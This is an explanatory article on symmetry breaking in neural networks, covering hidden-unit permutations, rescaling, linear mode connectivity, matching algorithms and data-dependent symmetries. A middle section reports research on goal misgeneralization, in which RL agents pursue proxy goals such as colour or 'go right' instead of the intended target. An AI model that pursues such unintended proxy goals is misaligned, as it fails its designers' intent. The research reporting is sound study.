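# Symmetry breaking in neural networks: relabelled hidden units versus changed behaviour

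## What does it mean for training to break a symmetry?

Training breaks a symmetry when it settles on one of several options that fit the training problem equally well. A neural network starts training from random numbers. Where the training data give no reason to favour one option, those numbers and other chance events during the run determine which one the network settles on. Some of these choices affect only which part of the network does which job, so they make no difference to the outputs. Others affect what the network responds to, and they change its outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

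*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) used the phrase "symmetry breaking" for a problem with the training method it presented, now called backpropagation. If all the adjustable numbers in a network start out equal, some of them stay equal to each other however long training lasts.

### Weights, functions and seeds

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The units that sit between the input and the output are hidden units. A very small network, with two hidden units and one output y, looks like this:

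h₁ = φ(w₁·x + b₁)  and  h₂ = φ(w₂·x + b₂)

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Here x is the input, φ is the fixed curve, w₁ and w₂ are the incoming weights of the two hidden units, and v₁ and v₂ are their outgoing weights. Training changes the offsets b₁ and b₂ as well as the weights.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice for a single example is half the squared difference between the output y and the correct answer t. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight were moved slightly on its own. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process many thousands of times.

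The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed. The seed fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. If a program generates the training environments, the seed may fix those too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a thousand maze-running agents, and each new seed gave an agent both new initial weights and new training mazes. A difference between two of these agents could therefore come from the weights or the mazes.

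A network's weights are a list of numbers, and its function is the rule that takes each input to an output. Quite different weights can produce the same outputs. Rumelhart and colleagues' standard exercise was exclusive-or, a task with two on-off inputs where the output should be on when exactly one input is on. They drew a solution by hand in which a hidden unit comes on when both inputs are on. In one of their training runs, the network learned nearly the mirror image of this solution, with a hidden unit that comes on when neither input is on. Both networks classify all four possible inputs correctly.

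### Why hidden units need different starting points

Suppose that the two hidden units in the small network start out identical, with the same incoming weights, the same offset and the same outgoing weight. For one training example, the gradients for unit j (where j is 1 or 2) are:

∂L/∂vⱼ = (y − t) · hⱼ

∂L/∂wⱼ = (y − t) · vⱼ · φ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) · x

Every quantity on the right-hand side has the same value for unit 1 as for unit 2. The gradient for the offset is the second line without the final x, so it is also the same for both units. Both units therefore take the same step and remain identical, and the same argument applies to every later step. Since h₁ and h₂ never differ, the output is always 2v₁h₁, and the network is equivalent to one with a single hidden unit.

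A network left with only one hidden unit cannot compute exclusive-or, at least when the inputs have no direct connection to the output. If the unit's activation function rises steadily, the output can only rise or only fall as the unit's weighted sum of the inputs grows, but exclusive-or needs the output to reverse direction.

Rumelhart and colleagues attributed the problem to how error signals travel backwards through the weights. The signals are proportional to the weights, so equal weights pass on equal signals. They solved this by starting from small random weights. Small values are enough because the balanced state is unstable. The researchers compared this state to a local maximum of the error, which the network never returns to once it has left.

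Textbooks now present the problem as a reason for random initialization. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that in a network with every weight at zero, each hidden layer would behave as if it contained a single neuron, and proposes drawing each weight independently from a probability distribution. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) considers a hidden layer whose weights all equal some constant. Most training computes each step from a small random batch of examples, which does not separate the identical units, but dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, does. Randomness can separate two identical units only if it affects them differently. Both units see the same batch, whereas dropout can switch off one and leave the other on.

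Random initial weights are the usual way to break the symmetry between hidden units, but they are not strictly necessary. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) built a deep image-recognition network in which almost all the weights started at zero and the units in a layer initially computed the same thing. It still reached high accuracy on standard benchmarks. The asymmetry came from the graphics processors, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable, and these tiny discrepancies were enough to make the units compute different things.

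Near-copies can also do harm. In experiments by the same researchers, a small network learned to read handwritten digits with groups of hidden units that started as replicas of one another. Ordinary training can in principle separate these replicas because, in the formula above, two units with the same incoming weights but different outgoing weights receive different gradients. But the fewer distinct units the network started with, the lower its test accuracy, and some results suggested that a replica could be worse than no unit at all. Adding a little independent noise to each replica largely restored the accuracy.

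Once the units differ, each can learn to detect a different feature. Suppose that in one run unit 1 comes to detect vertical strokes and unit 2 horizontal ones, and that in another run the same two detectors form in the reverse order. Both networks give the same output, because v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ equals v₂h₂ + v₁h₁. The task requires both detectors, but either unit can be either one. Reordering hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights is a relabelling, and a layer of n units has n! possible orders. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) classes relabelling among the transformations that leave a network's output unchanged on every input. Such a transformation is called a function-preserving symmetry.

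### When two features fit the training data equally well

Training can also leave open a choice unrelated to labels. For example, an agent (a program that takes actions) might be rewarded during training for reaching an object in a maze. In every training maze, the object is a yellow line. The agent could look for yellow or for a line and get the same reward either way.

Colour and shape are features, which are properties of the input that a network's output can depend on. As long as every goal is both yellow and line-shaped, the feature the agent uses can't be determined from training reward. Finding out requires putting the agent in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. This maze is off-distribution, meaning that it contains a kind of input that was absent from training. It is also a disambiguating test, because the two features, which always occurred together in training, now belong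 to different objects. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that changing only the seed could change which object an agent went for.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation in which two settings of the weights perform well on the training data but give different results on the test data. Which one training produces depends partly on random effects, such as the initial weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a given network and training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others.

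If a network's design makes colour far easier to learn than shape, agents trained from every seed may follow colour, even though the data never favoured it. In that case the training procedure determined a choice that the data left open, and the seed made no difference. The direction of such a bias is not obvious in advance. The agent that Langosco and colleagues tested usually went to the yellow gem, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on coloured shapes in mazes of their own design and found that shape tended to guide behaviour more strongly than colour. They trained each agent from a single seed, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much of an agent's preference was due to chance.

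### Goals in the behavioural sense

Saying that one agent has the goal of reaching yellow things and another the goal of reaching lines need not imply an intention inside either program. In the behavioural sense, a goal is the outcome that an agent competently and consistently brings about across situations, including new ones. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, and they explicitly do not require an inner representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. On their definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour, as "reach yellow" and "reach lines" both do in the training mazes.

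Langosco and colleagues make the idea more formal by comparing two explanations of the path an agent follows. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is carrying out a fixed rule with no particular aim. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, the agent counts as goal-directed, and the reward that fits best is its behavioural objective. This may differ from the objective its designers intended.

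A proxy goal earns full reward in training but differs from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to get a coin in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so going right was a perfect proxy for getting the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, getting past enemies and obstacles without difficulty.

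A proxy can survive even when training contains a few situations that expose it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if such situations are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the proxy can get close enough to the best possible average reward that a training method of limited precision may accept it. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. In the coin game, though, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

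The resulting failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and received repeated penalties, even though it could observe each one. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They call that a failure of capability, since no goal explains the behaviour.

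Goal misgeneralization and symmetry breaking overlap, but neither implies the other. If every seed produced the same proxy goal, the agents would misgeneralize, but chance would play no part. If some seeds produced agents that pursue colour and others produced agents that pursue shape, none of the agents would be wrong if the task's designer never had a view about which should count.

### Two kinds of difference

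Two trained networks that differ only by a relabelling of their hidden units give the same output on every input. If one network has instead learned to use colour and the other shape, their outputs will differ on some input, even if training never contained one like it. Zhao and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between symmetries that preserve the output on all data and looser ones that are guaranteed to preserve it only on a particular set of data.

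A single input on which two networks reliably disagree shows that they differ by more than a relabelling, but agreement on a thousand inputs doesn't show that they differ only by a relabelling, because every yellow thing in those inputs may happen to be a line.

A random start settles both kinds of choice in the same run and through the same weights. Two networks trained from different seeds will therefore almost always end up with different weights, whether or not they would ever behave differently. The difference may be only that the same hidden units are in another order, or it may mean that the networks will act differently when the situation changes.

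## Which changes to the weights leave every output unchanged?

A network with one hidden layer has two tables of weights. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and each column of W₂ holds the outgoing weights of one hidden unit. Without the offsets, the output for an input x is W₂φ(W₁x), where φ applies the same fixed curve to every unit. Reordering the units amounts to multiplying by a permutation matrix P, a square table of zeros and ones with a single one in each row and column. PW₁ has the rows of W₁ in a new order, and W₂Pᵀ has the columns of W₂ in the same new order. The output stays the same:

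W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x) = W₂ φ(W₁x)

Since φ applies the same function to every unit, reordering the units before applying φ gives the same result as reordering them afterward. Pᵀ then restores their original order, so PᵀP cancels. The argument doesn't depend on x, so the identity holds for every input. In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have its own reordering, as long as the weights on both sides of the layer are reordered to match.

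The units in a layer of 4 can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, and those in a layer of 10 in 3,628,800 ways. Each layer can be reordered independently, so a network with two hidden layers of 10 units has about 13 trillion equivalent copies. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) give this count in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* for networks in which all the units of a layer differ. Swapping two identical units leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't produce another copy.

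They also described a continuous path from one copy to another. One can bring the incoming weights of two units together until they are identical, make their outgoing weights equal, and then separate the units with their places exchanged. The loss rises along the way because, when the two units are identical, the network can compute only what a network with one fewer unit could. From that point, the layer's units can be put in any other order without the loss rising further.

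### Rescaling, sign flips and rotations

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the incoming weights and offset of a ReLU unit doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so each unit has a continuous range of equivalent weight settings, whereas reordering units gives only a finite number.

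A tanh unit, whose curve is S-shaped and symmetric about zero, allows a sign flip instead. Reversing the sign of all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Combined with reordering, this gives a layer of n tanh units 2ⁿ · n! equivalent arrangements, or 384 for four units.

If no curve separates two layers, the possibilities are much larger. The output is then W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix g:

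(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The matrix g can reorder, rescale, rotate or mix the units. For example, a unit that detects vertical strokes and one that detects horizontal strokes could become a unit that computes their sum and one that computes their difference, without changing the output. The network's outputs therefore don't determine what each unit in such a layer computes.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain pairs of layers like this. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a text, scores each pair of positions by comparing a "query" with a "key". The scores depend only on the product of the query weights and the transposed key weights, so they stay the same if the query weights are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the key weights by its inverse transpose. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists a similar freedom between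 a head's value weights and its output weights, and notes that the heads can also be reordered. Low-rank adaptation, a common way of adjusting a trained model, has the same freedom because it stores the adjustment as a product of two small matrices.

### When these symmetries are all there are

A list of symmetries is complete if any two settings of the weights that compute the same function are related by a symmetry on the list. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs from the early 1990s, by Sussmann and by Fefferman and Markel, that under certain conditions two tanh networks computing the same function have the same architecture and differ only by reordering and sign flips. Some conditions are unavoidable because, for example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output.

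The weights of a ReLU network are harder to determine from its outputs because a unit can be permanently off. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative offset. The ReLU units in the first hidden layer never output a negative number, so this unit never switches on, and small changes to its incoming weights don't change the network's output for any input. Neither reordering nor rescaling accounts for those changes.

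Reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on and off at exactly the same boundary. The results are weaker for deeper networks, where a non-negligible region of weight space has no further ("hidden") symmetries if every layer is wider than the input. The survey describes experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which hidden symmetries became rarer as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper.

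Henry and colleagues proved in 2025 that a simplified version of attention has exactly three kinds of symmetry. This version omits the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. They conjecture that restoring the softmax removes only one of the three, a simple rescaling, and numerical checks support this.

We can therefore show that two networks compute the same function by finding a symmetry that turns one network's weights into the other's. If no symmetry on the list does this, we can conclude that the networks compute different functions, but only if the list is complete.

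### Why every order is equally likely

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network and Pθ for the same weights with the hidden units reordered. Standard initialization draws the weights of a layer independently from one distribution, so the starting points θ and Pθ are equally probable. Both also have the same loss, whatever θ is, and it follows that the gradient at Pθ is the reordered gradient at θ. For a training step of size η, this gives:

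Pθ − η∇L(Pθ) = P(θ − η∇L(θ))

If two runs start with the same hidden units in different orders and receive the same batches of examples, their weights differ only by that reordering after every step. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes the different orders in independent runs to these two properties. For every run that ends with the vertical-stroke detector on unit 1, an equally probable run ends with it on unit 2. If two independent runs learn the same ten features in a ten-unit layer, the chance that the features end up in the same order is 1 in 3,628,800.

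The argument fails for rescaling. Making a unit's incoming weights c times larger makes their gradient c times smaller, but the rescaled run would need steps c times larger to match the original. Rescaling also changes how likely the starting weights are. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, note that training tends towards balanced incoming and outgoing weights. They therefore set rescaling aside and concentrate on reordering, where training is equally likely to produce any order of the units.

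### The conjecture that only the order differs

If network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped, the two networks give identical outputs. But averaging their weights gives both hidden units the same incoming weights, (w₁ + w₂)/2, and the same outgoing weight, (v₁ + v₂)/2, so the averaged network has only one effective hidden unit. Swapping B's units back before averaging would make the average identical to A.

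Entezari and colleagues conjectured that something similar explains why averaging two independently trained networks usually fails. They measured the failure by the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between two sets of weights, compared with what the losses at the two ends would predict:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α from 0 to 1 of L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

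Two networks have linear mode connectivity if this barrier is close to zero. According to the conjecture, if networks are wide enough, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches) finds become linearly connected once their hidden units are suitably reordered.

The paper proves a limited version for networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With d inputs and h hidden units, some reordering of the units keeps the gap between the interpolated network's output and the interpolated outputs below a bound that shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). The bound shrinks so slowly that, with ten inputs, halving it takes about 17 million times as many hidden units.

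Reordering can't remove every barrier. A linear network with a single hidden unit has nothing to reorder, and its output equals its input whether its incoming and outgoing weights are 10 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 10. Averaging these two networks gives weights of 5.05 and 5.05, which multiply the input by about 25.5. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) derive cases in which such a barrier grows without limit. They also prove that in linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices at least two units wide, a curve of zero loss can join any two perfect solutions after a suitable reordering. The reordering matters because a matrix with a positive determinant can't change continuously into one with a negative determinant while staying invertible, but swapping two units reverses the sign. This result is weaker than the conjecture,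 which concerns straight lines rather than curves.

Before any reordering, barriers vary greatly between networks. The table gives the average barriers that Entezari and colleagues measured on the training data for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), and photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, and their interchangeable units are whole filters.

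| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional, two layers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 (deep convolutional) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 (deep convolutional) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

These values look like error rates. If so, 0.90 on CIFAR-10 means the averaged network does no better than chance. Adding layers raised the barrier. Widening the shallow networks raised it until they were about large enough to fit the training data, then lowered it.

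To test the conjecture without searching through every possible order of the units, the researchers compared real pairs of networks with artificial pairs made by randomly reordering the units of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in both groups varied in nearly the same way with width, depth and dataset. This evidence is indirect, because two groups can have similar barriers for different reasons, particularly when the averaged networks in both groups do no better than guessing.

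They also searched for good orders by simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and gradually settles on better ones. This removed the barrier for some shallow networks on MNIST. It found nothing useful for the deep convolutional networks, even for the artificial pairs, which were built to have a perfect order, so a failed search is poor evidence that no good order exists.

### How matching algorithms find the order

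Later studies used better search methods. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, describe two of them in detail. Weight matching looks for the order that brings the weights of network B as close as possible to those of network A. The squared distance between two lists of numbers a and b is |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b. Reordering does not affect the lengths |a| and |b|, so the task is to make the inner product a·b as large as possible. The version that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced in *Git Re-Basin* in 2023 works as follows:

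1. Put the hidden layers in a random sequence and start with the first.
2. Compare every unit of A in that layer with every unit of B, by multiplying their corresponding weights and adding up the products. This gives a table of similarities.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Standard algorithms can do this without trying all n! orders.
4. Reorder B's units to match, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.
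5. Go on to the next layer, and repeat the whole procedure until the similarity stops improving.

The repetition is necessary because each table of weights between two hidden layers depends on the order of both, so reordering one layer changes the similarities in its neighbours. Finding the best combination of orders for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so the result is an approximation.

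Activation matching pairs units that produce similar outputs. The algorithm runs both networks on the same training examples, records the output of every unit on every example, and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity between records. For example, A's first unit might have a similarity of 0.1 with B's first unit and 0.9 with B's second, while A's second unit has similarities of 0.8 and 0.2. Keeping the order gives a total of 0.3 and swapping gives 1.7, so the algorithm swaps the units. A unit's record does not depend on how the other layers are ordered, so one pass through the layers is enough.

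Both methods assume that units with similar weights or similar outputs play the same role, and neither directly minimizes the barrier. Sharma and colleagues found activation matching more dependable overall. Weight matching relied on large weights that appear late in training, and it failed on some networks for which a good ordering of the units was found through activation matching or from a related pair of networks.

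### How well the conjecture holds up

The clearest support comes from wide, fully connected networks. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of such networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), then used activation matching to match the units of one network to those of the other. Reordering the units greatly lowered the barrier, and eliminated it in sufficiently wide networks.

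A barrier remained in narrow networks. The researchers could not rule out that a better order existed, but they also describe a counterexample that Ainsworth and colleagues constructed, using a small network on artificial data. It shows that narrow networks can differ by more than the order of their units, but it does not refute the conjecture, which applies only above some width.

Reordering reduced the barrier in convolutional networks, but a notable part of it remained in most of the settings that Benzing and colleagues tried, including wide networks. The size of the remaining barrier depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The barrier was very small at a low rate and much larger at rates close to the point where training becomes unstable. Whether two runs of the same architecture on the same data are near-copies or different networks may therefore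 depend on how they were trained.

Sharma and colleagues had more success with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using a version with a different normalization step. Reordering lowered the barrier from about 70 percentage points of error to between 3 and 8. They call such networks "essentially" linearly connected, meaning a small barrier may remain. For ResNet-20 they used networks four times the standard width, because earlier work had found much larger barriers at the standard width.

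They also tested whether reordering the hidden units carries over finer details. Pruning removes the smallest weights of a trained network in repeated rounds, with retraining in between, and produces a map of which weights to keep. The researchers transferred the map from one network to an independently trained one. After reordering, the second network could be pruned to about 7% of its weights and retrained to its original accuracy. Without reordering, the transferred map failed to preserve accuracy at every level of pruning they tried. The two networks seem to share a pattern of important connections, but with their hidden units in a different order.

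Nearly all of this evidence concerns pairs of networks, and Sharma and colleagues point out that the conjecture can mean two different things:

- Weak connectivity requires an order for each pair. B may need one order to match A and another to match C.
- Strong connectivity requires a single order for each network, such that all the networks are linearly connected with each other. There would then be a common numbering of the units across all runs.

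To look for strong connectivity, they trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it remained much higher than when they matched A directly to B. So there is good evidence for weak connectivity in wide networks but only a hint of strong connectivity, which merging several networks by averaging would need. The formal statement by Entezari and colleagues is stronger still, but their theorem proves only the weak version.

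Most of these experiments used image classifiers. Matching two transformers requires more than reordering their units, because the invertible matrices inside each attention head have to match too. Bürgin and colleagues cite several extensions of matching to transformers and to symmetries beyond reordering, including *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 experiments by Bürgin and colleagues include a vision transformer, which classifies images, with some of its weights fixed to distinguish the units.

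### When training settles the order

Sharma and colleagues took the order of hidden units that matched two networks at the end of training and applied it to checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved along the way. The barrier stayed between about 3 and 8 percentage points throughout. If units had exchanged roles during training, that order would have fit the earlier checkpoints badly, so the result suggests that the relabelling becomes fixed early in training.

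Low barriers at the first checkpoints prove little, since two untrained networks are both guessing and their average can hardly do worse. In a more demanding test, Benzing and colleagues trained two fully connected networks, found the order of hidden units that matched them, and applied it to the original random weights. The average of the two reordered starts classified images significantly better than chance, although it had never been trained. Averaging more than two starts improved accuracy further. In these networks, the initial random weights already contain much of the information about which unit will take on which role. The same procedure did not work notably better than chance for convolutional networks.

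In the larger networks, the order of the training examples stopped affecting how the units of one network corresponded to those of another after roughly 5 epochs (passes through the training data). Sharma and colleagues copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies with the examples in different orders. When they made the copies after this point, copies of the same network ended up without a barrier between them. The reordering of hidden units that matched the two original networks also matched their copies.

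Weight matching detects the correspondence much later. On intermediate checkpoints, it failed until about epoch 80, although the order from the end of training already worked well on those checkpoints. It succeeded sooner in the layers closest to the input. A failed match early in training may therefore be a failure of the method, and the units may already have their roles.

### Fixing the roles in advance

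All orderings of the hidden units are equally likely only because the starting distribution treats the units alike, so a different start can favour one order. In *Breaking Random-Init Symmetry*, Al Ammiri proposes giving certain first-layer units fixed, non-random weights and making the middle layers start close to copying their inputs. The reordered networks still compute the same function, but they are no longer equally probable. In tests on four regression tasks and a small image classifier, networks given this start ended up close together in weight space even with different seeds. Pairs with standard random starts were about ten times further apart. Matching the specially initialized networks with Git Re-Basin showed that their units were already in the same order.

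Other designs remove the symmetry from the network itself. In 2024, Lim and colleagues introduced networks that permanently fix a random selection of weights, with the same selection and values in every run. If each unit has a different set of fixed weights, exchanging two units generally requires changing some of them, so reordering is formally no longer a symmetry. One would expect independent runs to assign the same roles to the same units, and averaging their weights to work without first matching the units.

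Bürgin and colleagues found that this depends on the values of the fixed weights. When the fixed weights were all zero, which disconnected each unit from some of its inputs, averaging without reordering failed about as badly as in ordinary networks, and reordering lowered the barrier about as well. When the fixed weights were large, averaging worked without reordering in fully connected networks on MNIST and, to a lesser degree, in ResNets on CIFAR-10.

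Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to have similar values, so a unit that ignores one pixel can often recover its value from others. Two units with different missing inputs can therefore learn the same features, which makes them interchangeable on the data, or nearly so, even though they are formally different. Large fixed weights instead make each unit more likely to learn some features than others, because some features require much larger changes to the trainable weights and training tends to find solutions with small weights.

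One experiment isolated the effect of redundant inputs. The researchers generated two random numbers for each example and copied each to between one and ten of the network's 20 inputs. Each hidden unit received no signal from a random subset of the inputs. When there was only one copy of each number, a unit lost information if it missed that input, and the units took on consistent roles and averaging worked. The barrier returned with many copies, because a unit could get the same number from another input.

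Large fixed weights don't always help either. In a layer of 64 units, the fixed weights can give every unit a distinct preference only if the data vary in enough independent directions. On artificial data that varied in 32 directions, averaging two networks without reordering lowered training accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. The drop was 15.7 points with 8 directions and 46.4 with 2, though each figure comes from only two pairs of networks. Stronger preferences also limit the features that a network can learn with small weights.

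The remaining interchangeability in these networks is a training-set symmetry, because it preserves the output only on inputs like those in training. If two pixels always have the same value in the training images, a unit can use either one without changing the loss. But the choice can change the output on a new image where the two pixels differ.

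## How can random initial weights decide which feature controls behaviour?

Random initial weights can determine which of two matching pixels a hidden unit uses, much as they determine the order of the hidden units. But the choice of pixel can affect what the network does.

### Symmetries of the training set and symmetries of the function

Let f(θ, x) be the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, and let T be a reversible rule for changing the weights, such as "swap unit 1 with unit 2". Two sets of rules matter:

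- H contains the rules that leave the output unchanged on the training inputs, so that f(Tθ, x) = f(θ, x) for every θ and every x in the training data.
- K contains the rules that leave the output unchanged on all inputs, so that the same equation holds for every possible x.

H contains the training-set symmetries, which preserve the network's output on every training input. K contains the function-preserving symmetries, which preserve it on every possible input, so K lies inside H. The choices that affect behaviour are those in H but not in K. Relabelling the hidden units is in K. Swapping the weights on two pixels that always match in training is in H but not in K, because it can change the output on an image where the pixels differ.

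Many different weight settings can implement the same change in behaviour. If T is in H, applying T and then relabelling the hidden units gives the same function as applying T alone. The training data therefore leave open far fewer behaviours than there are weight settings.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call the members of H "data-dependent symmetries". They also describe a looser kind that preserves only an average over the data, so individual outputs can change if the changes cancel. Real networks seldom meet any of these definitions exactly. Two trained networks usually give slightly different outputs even on their training data, whereas H describes the ideal case in which they agree completely.

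### How much freedom the training data leave

A network with more hidden units than training examples has a great many symmetries in H that are not in K. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give a recipe for constructing them. Suppose that a network has 20 inputs, 100 hidden units in one layer and a single output, and that there are ten training examples:

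1. Choose ten hidden units as compensators and leave their incoming weights alone.
2. Change the incoming and outgoing weights of the other 90 units in any way. This shifts the output on each of the ten examples.
3. Solve for new outgoing weights for the compensators that cancel all ten shifts. There are ten equations and ten unknowns, so there is exactly one solution unless the compensators' responses to the examples are linearly dependent.

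Each of the 90 units has 21 weights, so 1,890 of the network's 2,100 weights can vary freely without changing its output on the ten training examples, but its output on an eleventh example can change.

The researchers also trained a program to find such changes. In a small network with one training input, it changed the affected weights by a median of 12% and barely altered the output on that input, but the new weights altered the output on other inputs much more. They then applied the method to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using a single passage of 16 tokens (short pieces of text) as the data. The program changed one hidden unit and adjusted others to compensate, which changed the model's output on the passage about 129 times less than a random change of similar size did.

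The edits to Pythia-1B changed the selected weights by a median of only 0.069%, and one short passage constrains a model far less than its whole training set does. The experiment shows that large models have approximate symmetries of this kind, but not that different seeds lead to different choices among them.

### Why neither feature is more likely to win

Suppose that two features, A and B, predict the label equally well. Let s be the operation that swaps them in an input, and let S be the matching swap of the weights, so that f(Sθ, x) = f(θ, sx). If A and B are two inputs of a fully connected network, S exchanges the weights leading out of input A with those leading out of input B. A run is then as likely to end up relying more on A as on B, provided that three conditions hold:

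1. Swapping A and B turns the training data into themselves, labels included.
2. The starting points θ and Sθ are equally probable.
3. The update rule respects the swap, meaning that a run from Sθ ends at the swapped version of the point where the run from θ ends.

Gradient descent meets the third condition whenever the data meet the first. The swap leaves the data unchanged, so L(Sθ) = L(θ). S only exchanges weights, as a reordering P of the hidden units does, so by the same argument as for P, two runs that start as mirror images remain mirror images after every step. With random batches, the mirror run must use mirrored batches, which are as probable as the originals.

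Now let R(θ) be the network's reliance on A minus its reliance on B. Feature reliance is how far the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, here measured on test inputs that treat A and B alike. Swapping the weights reverses the sign, so R(Sθ) = −R(θ). Every run that ends with R above zero has an equally probable mirror run that ends with R below zero. Hence:

P(R > 0) = P(R < 0)

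If exact ties have probability zero, both probabilities are one half.

Equal odds can affect behaviour here, unlike in the case of hidden-unit order. Because P belongs to K, two networks that are mirror images under P give the same output for every input, whereas two that are mirror images under S can give opposite answers when A and B disagree. If A equals B in every training example, S belongs to H. The proof also covers data in which A and B sometimes differ, as long as each such example has a mirrored partner with the same label and frequency.

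In *On the non-universality of deep learning*, Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) call a training procedure equivariant if training on transformed data gives the correspondingly transformed functions with the same probabilities. For fully connected networks with independently drawn initial weights, gradient descent has this property for any reordering of the inputs, under mild conditions. A particular trained network may therefore respond to A and ignore B even though the training procedure does not itself favour either feature. Convolutional networks have less symmetry of this kind. Their training is equivariant to shifts of the whole image, at least if the edges wrap around, but not in general to swapping two arbitrary pixels.

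*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that if the starting distribution of weights is symmetric and the architecture has no built-in preference, the distribution stays symmetric throughout training. The average output of many networks is then the same for an input and its swapped version. Most of the individual networks are not symmetric, though, and the average can hide a large disagreement, because half of them may follow A and the other half B.

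### A symmetric problem that does not produce a split

The proof doesn't say how strongly any one run prefers one feature to the other. In linear regression from zero, for example, every run ends in a tie. Let both features equal the label y, which is either +1 or −1, and let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On every training example the loss is:

L = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

The two weights start at zero and have the same gradient, so they take the same steps and stop when they add up to 1, at ½ each. On the input (+1, −1), where the features point to different labels, the output is ½ − ½ = 0. Weights of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, would fit the training data just as well, but training from zero never reaches them.

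The network stays symmetric because it started symmetric. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) proves that a gradient step on a function with a symmetry preserves whatever part of that symmetry the current point already has. Two identical hidden units stay identical for the same reason. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe exactly symmetric weights as states that gradient-based training cannot leave.

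A random start removes the exact tie between the weights but has little other effect in linear regression. If the weights start at 0.12 and 0.10, training still changes both by the same amount, so they end at 0.51 and 0.49, still 0.02 apart. The random start determines which weight is larger, but the output on (+1, −1) is only 0.02. A clear preference for one feature needs something that enlarges the initial difference.

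### How multiplying weights enlarges a small difference

Multiplication between layers can do this. Suppose that each feature passes through L layers and that the network multiplies it by the same weight wᵢ in each layer. Its effective weight is then wᵢ^L, and the output is:

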